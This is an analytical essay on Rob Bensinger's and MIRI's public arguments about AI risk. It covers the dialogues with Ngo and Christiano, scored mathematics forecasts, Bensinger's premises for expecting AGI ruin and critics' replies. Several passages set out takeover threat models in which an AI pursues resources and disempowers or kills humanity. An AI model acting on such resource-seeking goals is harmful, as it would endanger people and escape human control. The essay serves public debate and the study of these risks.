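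They then disagreed about how to test Yudkowsky's theory. Ngo asked for predictions made in advance using the idea of consequentialism, because he could not tell whether it was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky objected that nobody would test calculus that way, and that one should ask whether the planets fit the mathematics. Ngo answered that the application of calculus to planets is clearly defined, whereas Yudkowsky had in his head an abstraction that Ngo lacked. Ngo has the better argument, because outsiders cannot check a theory whose central idea they cannot grasp, and Yudkowsky had already admitted to having little luck explaining what theorem proving, science and taking over the world have in common.

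Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano thought that systems such as the language model GPT-3 already contained essentially the technology for AGI, and that developers would scale it up over the coming decades, with its effects growing gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive unexpectedly, and that it would then very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. The pace matters for safety because gradual progress would give people more chances to learn from weaker systems.

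Bensinger made his own argument in section 12.1 of the logs, during a discussion of technology forecasting that ran from 23 September to 2 October. He said that AGI's properties are a question of computer science. If so, whether AGI will arrive smoothly depends on how the software works, and the history of other inventions is limited evidence. He had made a similar point in his 2015 reply to Brooks, that one would need to understand AGI rather well before predicting with confidence when it would arrive. The argument is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of gradual progress, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden leap. It also leaves forecasters with little evidence to use, because nobody in 2021 had worked out the computer science of AGI.

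### Trouble with the format

Yudkowsky saw some of the problems before the first log was published. In a note that he kept brief at Bensinger's request, he explained that he had come with guesses about where Ngo was stuck and started by addressing them, while Ngo had come with questions. On rereading, Yudkowsky thought this made him look evasive. He wrote that the discussion would have gone better if both had stated their positions first.

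Yudkowsky added a second note about summaries, which he expected to spread further than the dialogue. He asked people not to call any argument his "main" one, since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have answered someone else differently. They could write "Eliezer replied that" instead. When Shah drafted a summary for his Alignment Newsletter that began with Yudkowsky's "main argument", Yudkowsky objected by email. Shah agreed to change the wording but asked what the main argument was, if there was one, because that would help readers. His request was reasonable, since Yudkowsky's rule protects him from misquotation but also makes it hard for a critic to know which argument to refute.

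Readers had similar difficulties. One LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky seldom gave Ngo a plain yes or no and kept using "pivotal act" without defining it. The commenter found this odd because Yudkowsky had explained things well in the Sequences. Another reader defended the answers as clearer than a bare "yes" and linked to a definition of the term. An editor with more freedom to change the log could have put that definition at the top.

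The series ran to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count, and a reader who admired it asked whether anyone would invest in summarising it. Bensinger had written a few lines on each log for MIRI's index page, which he called an "extremely cursory job", and did not plan to do more. He hoped other people would write in-depth partial summaries that included their own views. MIRI therefore avoided deciding what its opponents had meant, but newcomers had to rely on the full transcript and a page of notes.

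In a later LessWrong review, someone who had helped Bensinger edit an early version of the first log called it perhaps the best of the series. The reviewer agreed with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares said there but found the argument "kind of closed off", because anyone who accepts it will find it much harder to make headway on alignment. Over the previous two years, the reviewer had invested in a research community whose plans assumed that these arguments were false, and now considered this one of the biggest mistakes of their life. Although many of the reviewer's plans were in motion before MIRI published the log, the reviewer thought that closer engagement with the dialogues, or a more accessible version that also asked what to do next, might have prevented the mistake.

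The participants did not converge either. Ngo concluded that further debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements, and that it would be more productive to try to reason within Yudkowsky's worldview and find new explanations for his conclusions. MIRI closed the series with an open question session on LessWrong, where the main participants were most likely to answer on 2 March 2022. One reader asked what the discussions had been for, if nearly everyone already gave catastrophe more than a 5% chance. Shah replied that he had wanted to learn how Yudkowsky pictured AI working. He said that gaining a new picture he believed in would have been worth more than the rest of his year's work. He hadn't particularly expected that to happen, but he could now state Yudkowsky's position much better.

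Bensinger agreed with Shah and listed questions on which people in the field differed. *What is AI alignment about?* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, reproduces the list, which has sixteen entries under five headings:

| Heading | Examples of what researchers dispute |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard it is, and whether it is more like writing a secure operating system that works first time or like the engineering of the Manhattan Project |
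| Deployment | What the first AGI should do, and whether to plan for one large disruptive act or for slow regulation and agreements |
| Information spread | How much research to keep secret |
| Path to AGI | Whether scaling current systems is enough, how continuous progress will be, and whether there will be warning shots |
| Actors | Whether a large company, a start-up, academics or a government gets there first, and what governments should do |

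The blogger doubted that human-level AI would ever exist and had read only bits of the conversations, but saved the list for future reference. The list is probably the project's most useful page for someone new to the subject. It shows that two people who both give catastrophe a 30% chance may still disagree about nearly every way of trying to prevent it.

### Mathematics as a test

A raw transcript should be most useful years later, when readers can compare what people said with what happened. They have had two chances to do so in mathematics.

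In the first conversation, on 5 September 2021, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out AIs that "make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all". Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. He said he would not know how to build such an AI safely, but if proving theorems were enough to save the world, he would want everyone to pursue that. If the world needed only a machine-readable proof of one theorem "mildly far out of human reach", such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, he thought it plausible, though not certain, that a "shallow mind" that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns could supply it without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

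On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. No version exists that a person could follow. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

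AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics, and people are still alive to check it. This does not refute Yudkowsky's answer, because he had not ruled it out, and a summary saying he predicted otherwise would have been wrong. He also anticipated a proof that only machines could read. But the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, which is more than mildly out of reach, and Claude is a general-purpose model rather than a narrow store of proof patterns. Yudkowsky had also told Ngo that a system trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably be safe at the level of a "village idiot", and that he was more worried about the level of Einstein. The proof counts somewhat against that worry, but it is impossible to say how much, because he gave no probability for it and did not define the levels.

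The proof doesn't clearly support Ngo either. He had imagined an AI that was far better than people at proving theorems but had no goals about the outside world, and perhaps understood only mathematics. A general model that proves theorems fits Yudkowsky's point that abilities tend to come together, and the proof doesn't show what goals, if any, the model has.

The forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems, are easier to score. In a comment thread in November 2021, a reader mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting a gold-medal challenge by 2025. Yudkowsky replied, "My probability is at least 16%". When he saw that the challenge required developers to release their software beforehand, he specified that his estimate was for the technical capability existing by the end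 of 2025.

Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at 4%. He then looked through ten past contests and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do. Four looked out of reach, four looked tough but possible, and two looked manageable, partly because contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four problems. He wrote that he deserved to lose some points for his 4%. He raised his forecast to 8% for gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem.

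Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, collected these figures and stated in advance what he would conclude from them. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024, but no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. An experimental OpenAI model did so in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

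Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the evidence favours him by

16% : 8% = 2 : 1

A failure by AI would have favoured Christiano by only 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 to 1. A commenter thought that even two to one was far too strong a reason to trust Yudkowsky more in general, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote. The caution is right, because both men had considered gold unlikely and Yudkowsky was only less surprised.

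The result bears on their larger dispute mainly because Christiano had said it would. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, the sudden kind of progress Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But in the same post he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on whether progress is continuous. These statements are hard to reconcile, and readers can see this because he published his reasoning as well as his numbers. After the original exchange, Christiano had to fix the dates, define what counted as a gold medal and collect both forecasts before the bet could be scored. Nobody did the same for Ngo's question about mathematics.

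### AI Views Snapshots

In December 2023, Bensinger complained that people on Twitter argued about AI risk by sorting one another into tribes such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". His next attempt, *AI Views Snapshots* (Bensinger, 2023), was a one-page form they could fill in and post instead, assigning probabilities to about a dozen statements. Many concerned "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These covered whether it would exist by 2035 or by 2100, whether AIs would be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, and whether they would do so. Other statements covered whether researchers would solve enough of alignment, how reasonably governments would behave, and whether never building such AI would be a huge tragedy.

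He put his own answers behind a link so they would not influence anyone else's. This precaution recalls his worry about the 2021 survey. A user called Tetraspace made a web version, and another reader built a spreadsheet for comparing answers. Several LessWrong users posted completed forms. One gave researchers a better than 99% chance of solving enough of the alignment problem.

Audrey Tang, then a government minister in Taiwan, also filled one in. Tang expected STEM+ AI to exist by 2035 but not by 2100. These answers seemed contradictory until Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much, with help from better ways of working together, that AI would no longer surpass them. The numbers alone would have misled people, but they led someone to ask the right question within a few comments, which the long transcripts had often failed to do.

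Some of the wording was unclear in ways that no short explanation could fix. One statement was that if AI wiped out humanity and colonised the universe, the future would go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better. A commenter asked what probability to give if an AI-only future had a 1% chance of being great and a human one had a 40% chance, with both otherwise mediocre. Answers of 1% and 60% are both defensible, depending on how one compares the two futures. Another respondent asked whether "disempower" covered an aligned AI that took control and created a good world.

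One reader of the form noticed that Bensinger gave technical research only about a 10% chance of being more useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes. The reader found this a little worrying from someone at an organisation known for technical research, and asked whether he thought too little time was left or had lost hope in the research itself.

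## Arguing in public as MIRI changed course, 2022 to 2024

Bensinger spent much of 2021 collecting and editing other people's arguments. Over the next three years, while still working for MIRI, he posted many of his own on LessWrong. He writes on his profile that his posts reflect his own views, and not necessarily MIRI's, unless he indicates otherwise. He adds that the two "agree about an awful lot".

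The disclaimer lets him publish quickly and leaves Yudkowsky and Soares free to disagree with him. In May 2023, without waiting for colleagues to endorse or correct it, he released a long argument for AGI ruin, the view that building AGI with anything like present methods and institutions will probably kill everyone or destroy humanity's future. But readers have good reasons to take such posts for MIRI's position. MIRI's website has a copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a post in which Bensinger said he was speaking for himself and "not necessarily for Eliezer". A MIRI researcher had also commented on a draft. One LessWrong reader, explaining how people might misread the post, said they didn't know Bensinger well and pictured him as "a generic MIRI/LW type".

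### Rules for debate

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Bensinger compares several habits that people recommend for arguing well. ITT stands for Ideological Turing Test, a name coined by the economist Bryan Caplan. A person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts it. Bensinger wants people to get an opponent's beliefs and reasoning right and doesn't care whether they can imitate the jargon.

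Steelmanning means answering a stronger argument than the one the opponent gave. Bensinger finds it useful for brainstorming. But he argues that what somebody believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes that question harder to answer. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Bensinger likes the term "charity" even less, because people use it to mean reading accurately, reading generously and being polite. He would rather they pursued accuracy and friendliness as separate goals.

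In the comments on *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad*, one reader defended steelmanning with the example of a philosopher answering another philosopher's paper. If the paper's argument fails but a similar one works, the reader argued, the critic needs to notice, because the aim is to find out whether the conclusion is true. Bensinger agreed that people should consider the strong arguments on both sides, but objected that in conversation they often replace the claim itself with one they find more plausible. The reader then described arguing about free will for more than an hour with a religious person who turned out to agree on the substance and object only to the wording. The reader thought a steelman would have avoided the long argument. An ITT would probably have avoided it too, if either of them had stopped to restate the other's view.

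Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer and not the Ernest Davis whom Bensinger answered in 2015, thought Bensinger had the ranking backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack Davis (2024) admits that he couldn't pass an ITT for believers in extrasensory perception, but he doesn't much mind because he wants to know whether it exists, not how its believers think. He compares steelmanning to programming, where people routinely fix the flaws in a colleague's suggestion as they accept it. This describes two people working on a shared problem well. Bensinger's advice suits arguments in which each side suspects that the other has misunderstood it, and MIRI had many of those.

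In February 2023, Bensinger published *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a broader list of ten norms. They include answering arguments only with arguments and never with threats, never steering anyone towards false beliefs, letting people judge one step of an argument without taking a position on the rest, and considering what the world would look like if one were wrong. He also asks people to put numbers on their uncertainty and to show goodwill, which for him includes preferring forgiveness to punishment.

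Zack Davis (2023), in *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”*, objected to calling a list of guidelines "the basics". He thought the basics were the laws of probability that explain why a guideline works, just as the laws of physics explain why a motor works. He could connect most of the guidelines to those laws, but not the one on goodwill, since he saw no reason why a harsher discussion should reach more wrong answers. One possible reply is that people who expect punishment for admitting a mistake will admit fewer of them, but Bensinger's post doesn't make that argument. Davis also thought that Bensinger's suggestion to argue as if on the opponent's side conflicted with the rule against deception. A later reviewer questioned that rule because a teacher may reasonably replace a true but useless picture with a less accurate, more practical one.

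### The case for AGI ruin

Two months later Bensinger set out his reasons for expecting catastrophe in a Twitter thread, which he then expanded. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work, had wanted something simpler than *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's long post of June 2022.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) gives his ten reasons for expecting ruin from "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. He chose this term because some definitions of AGI might already have covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

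Bensinger begins with the power of general reasoning. Human brains can do astrophysics and every other science, although evolution never selected them for it. He expects AI to pass human scientists very soon after matching them. People have small working memories and can barely multiply long numbers in their heads, while engineers can optimise an AI for science directly and give it more computing power. Any one of several such advantages might put AI far ahead, and it could stay near the human level only if its abilities fell within a narrow range.

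Bensinger's next reason, and his most original, is that the danger lies in plans and not in anything mysterious about the machine. He considers all the plans that would achieve something far beyond present technology, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks that picking one at random, favoring short plans, and carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because almost any hard goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. People use resources, are made of them, and might build a competing AI. Bostrom had called this pattern "instrumental convergence", and Bensinger had used a version of it against Searle in 2015.

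He then argues that machine learning will produce plans more like the random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. People's plans are usually safe because people are weak and because their brains contain complicated machinery that makes them care about one another. Training does not copy that machinery. He thinks it doesn't help much that language models learn to imitate human writing, since a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud.

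The other reasons concern time, engineering and institutions:

- AGI is probably not 50 or 150 years away and could well be 5 or 15.
- Researchers don't know how to align it and have made little progress in ten years.
- New safety-critical software usually fails in ways its makers did not expect, and here they are also racing.
- Neither the field nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously.
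- Developers cannot see how their systems work and can train them only on imperfect stand-ins for what people want.
- Nobody has a clear path to certain abilities that a safe project would need, such as checking that an AI designing nanotechnology is thinking only about one particular room.

The timelines are much shorter than those in MIRI's 2016 FAQ. To support them, Bensinger quotes Soares's 2021 remark that really good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". AI has since become very good at proving theorems, so by Soares's measure full AGI should be close.

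#### Which premises carry the weight

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, offers five premises, which in plainer words are these:

1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can.
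2. Without such breakthroughs, they won't value human survival.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make them capable of killing everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs very probably won't come in time, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs very probably won't come in time.

"Early" means within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it can build such a system within a year. Bensinger attributes much of the difficulty to this short period. If people had decades to study STEM-level AGI before a catastrophe, they could pass laws and try approaches that might fail.

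The argument depends mostly on its claims about alignment. Premise 1 assumes that a careless developer would build something dangerous, which is fairly easy to believe, but it also depends on what Bensinger calls a "much stronger claim", that the most careful developers would fail too if their AI were powerful enough to stop everyone else's. Premise 2 likewise requires that these developers fail to give their AI even the small part of human morality needed to avoid a disaster.

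Bensinger says his argument rests on only modest assumptions about society. Moskovitz had suggested that MIRI's argument was almost more sociology than computer science, and the researcher Stefan Schubert pointed out that only one of the ten reasons concerned society's response. In a follow-up six days after the original post, Bensinger gave an example of what he assumes: if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. He would still expect catastrophe if a public panic delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055. Yet he had also written that he would be "outright optimistic" if AGI were 200 years away. On his view, then, a long enough delay would save people, so how long society can hold AI back matters more than his answer implies.

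The structured version has a weak point in premise 5. Bensinger calls it "very likely" that no breakthroughs will come and then says that he only "weakly" predicts this. As he notes, the conclusion requires only that no breakthrough be big enough, and he should have made that the premise. The strong defaults also add up to less than they seem to. If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of one another, the chance that all four were true would be

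0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Bensinger anticipates the objection and says he could switch to a probabilistic argument or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough, but that stipulation will not persuade anyone who doubts the premises. His April post gives a better answer: there are many routes to disaster, so humanity might not survive even if one premise were false. He grants there that this is not decisive, because NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things must go right at once.

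#### Replies from critics

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, called the Twitter version "a terrible framing" for the basics. He was worried precisely about agents that try to achieve goals, and Bensinger seemed to be calling that a misconception. Ngo had once tried to teach beginners all his own subtleties about agency, and it had failed badly. Bensinger replied in the comments that he had written the post to summarise his own reasons, not to make the most digestible case for others. But he put goals back in when writing for Chalmers's readers, defining them broadly as steering towards outcomes.

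Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disputed the comparison with random plans. Bensinger copied Pope's reply into the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* and noted that he had not answered it. Pope argued that training does not pick at random from all the networks that perform well, and that human plans also come from a search process and don't look random. Another commenter asked whether it wasn't enough that an AI's tendencies would differ from ours. Pope answered that people's tendencies also differ without making them all disastrous to one another, and that training on human writing gives networks some human-like tendencies.

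Pope's reply seriously weakens the comparison, which Bensinger admits in a footnote is not a particularly good approximation. But an AI that thinks like a person could still be dangerous. A commenter who considered language models "extremely human, not alien at all" agreed that being humanlike would not make them safe by default.

Another reader asked why most successful plans would be lethal. A plan that includes taking over the world may be longer and more complicated than one that doesn't. If an AI accepted the first plan that seemed good enough, instead of the one most likely to succeed, it might well choose a harmless one. In the May post, Bensinger discusses limits on how hard an AI optimises, which are related to the quantilizers that MIRI was studying in 2015. He warns that such limits might cripple the system, or that a mild optimiser might build a successor that isn't mild. These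 are reasons for caution, but they don't show that most successful plans are lethal.

Several people disputed how quickly AI would progress. One noted that Bensinger's evidence mostly shows that AI could eventually become far more intelligent than people, not that it will do so quickly, just as the physical limit on the height of buildings is far above any existing skyscraper but nobody expects a sudden jump to 50,000 metres. A commenter named Ryan expected fast but fairly steady improvement and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. Bensinger explained that he was ruling out having decades to work with STEM-level AGI, but not a few years. Two and a half safe years would hardly change his estimate, though six would start to give him more hope. This makes his position easier to defend than the word "immediately" in his first reason suggests, but it also means that he and Ryan disagreed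 about alignment at least as much as about speed.

The most persistent objection concerns confidence. In a footnote Bensinger reproduces an exchange in which Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky why the existence of informed optimists didn't lower his estimate. Yudkowsky answered that one cannot "milk success out of uncertainty", any more than a badly understood rocket will land safely because many people have theories about why it should. That is a fair reply to someone who treats ignorance as a reason to expect even odds. It doesn't answer Englander, who was asking how much weight to give to other models. Someone who gives 80% weight to a model with a 95% risk, and 20% to a model with a 10% risk, should put the total at

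0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%

Yudkowsky could say that the optimists deserve almost no weight, but he would have to show it from their arguments.

### Did MIRI misjudge how well AI would understand people?

In autumn 2023 the dispute turned to MIRI's own record. GPT-4 followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and critics asked whether MIRI had expected this to be much harder. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote the most careful version of this criticism. He addressed it to "the main MIRI people", meaning Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, though he recognised that each had his own views.

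Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates the problem of writing down or otherwise obtaining a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from the problem of making an AI care about maximising it. He argues that MIRI used to describe both as hard, and that GPT-4 has largely dealt with the first, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer. He does not accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

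Barnett's evidence comes from MIRI's own examples. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a wish-granting machine to get their mother away from a burning building, which the machine does by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Barnett also went back to Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". On his reading, Bensinger's genie carries out the goal its programmers wrote down and ignores what they meant, so a better way of writing down goals would be real progress.

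Bensinger called the idea that MIRI's case had depended on AI being bad at language "a weirdly common misunderstanding", and said MIRI had explicitly denied it in its first technical research agenda, from 2014. He argued that even if the wish-granting machine were a good conversationalist, somebody would still have to get the right content into its goals. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science, and that this had changed some of their models. Yudkowsky, more impatient, said he had always expected superintelligences to predict people well, and that any reading of his old essays that suggested otherwise must be mistaken.

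Soares tried to restate Barnett's argument well enough to pass something like an Ideological Turing Test. As he understood it, Barnett was claiming that MIRI had expected an AI to need a lot of work before it could say what to do when a woman in labour needs a lift to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. Soares objected that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding a target that stays good when something very powerful optimises for it, rather than answering such questions. Barnett replied that one version of the summary came close to his argument, but he disputed the objection. Another commenter thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what they would want after much more knowledge and reflection.

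Barnett's historical argument is stronger than MIRI's. MIRI's speakers presented misstated goals as a serious difficulty, using examples that ordinary human judgement would have resolved, and those examples are less worrying if a model has such judgement. But MIRI has the stronger argument about what follows from this. Barnett himself says that GPT-4's good answers don't prove that it cares about human values, and a function that judges ordinary cases correctly may go badly wrong when an AI uses it to search for the highest-rated outcome. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says GPT-4's good behaviour is more plausibly real than fake and treats this as significant evidence that alignment is easier, though he agrees that it doesn't settle the matter for smarter-than-human AI. Bensinger had written in May that a sufficiently capable AI that only wanted paperclips would also want to understand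 people, so he had little reason to count understanding as evidence of good intentions.

### MIRI goes public

Bensinger argued for more openness before MIRI adopted it as a strategy. In June 2022 he wrote that information about AGI spread too slowly among researchers because they feared sounding strange, and that he increasingly favoured being "way too blunt and candid". His one exception was public debate about exactly how developers might reach AGI, which he thought unwise because better predictions could help them get there sooner.

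Yudkowsky took the argument to a much larger audience. In February 2023 he gave a bleak interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Bensinger posted transcripts of the interview and a follow-up question session, with help from three volunteers. On 29 March Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that the six-month pause proposed in a recent open letter was not enough, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Bensinger's ten reasons appeared less than three weeks later, when many people were first hearing these ideas.

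Other people led the reorganisation that followed. In October 2023 Malo Bourgon went from chief operating officer of MIRI to chief executive, Soares went from executive director to president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Bourgon's strategy update of January 2024 put policy first, communications second and research third. This was a large change for an institute that had spent most of its history on mathematical theory. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In May Gretta Duleba, who managed communications, published a plan for persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

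Bensinger argued for the same policy in his own name. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long report in which he predicted superintelligence within the decade and urged the United States to stay ahead of China in building it. Bensinger replied on X and copied the reply to LessWrong. He thought Aschenbrenner was right to expect AGI and superintelligence soon, although he saw "a lot of holes" in Aschenbrenner's arguments for this. They disagreed about whether anyone could control the result. Aschenbrenner hoped researchers could muddle through on alignment while the country raced. Bensinger thought a race would end in disaster whoever won, and wanted a global halt instead. He follows his own rules for debate rather well in the reply, starting with what Aschenbrenner got right and then identifying the one question on which their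 policies depend.

He also wrote on MIRI's behalf. In its December 2024 end-of-year update, he reported on MIRI's new strategy and the teams it was setting up to carry it out. In 2025 he posted on LessWrong MIRI's new introduction to AI as an extinction threat, and joined the campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares published that September.
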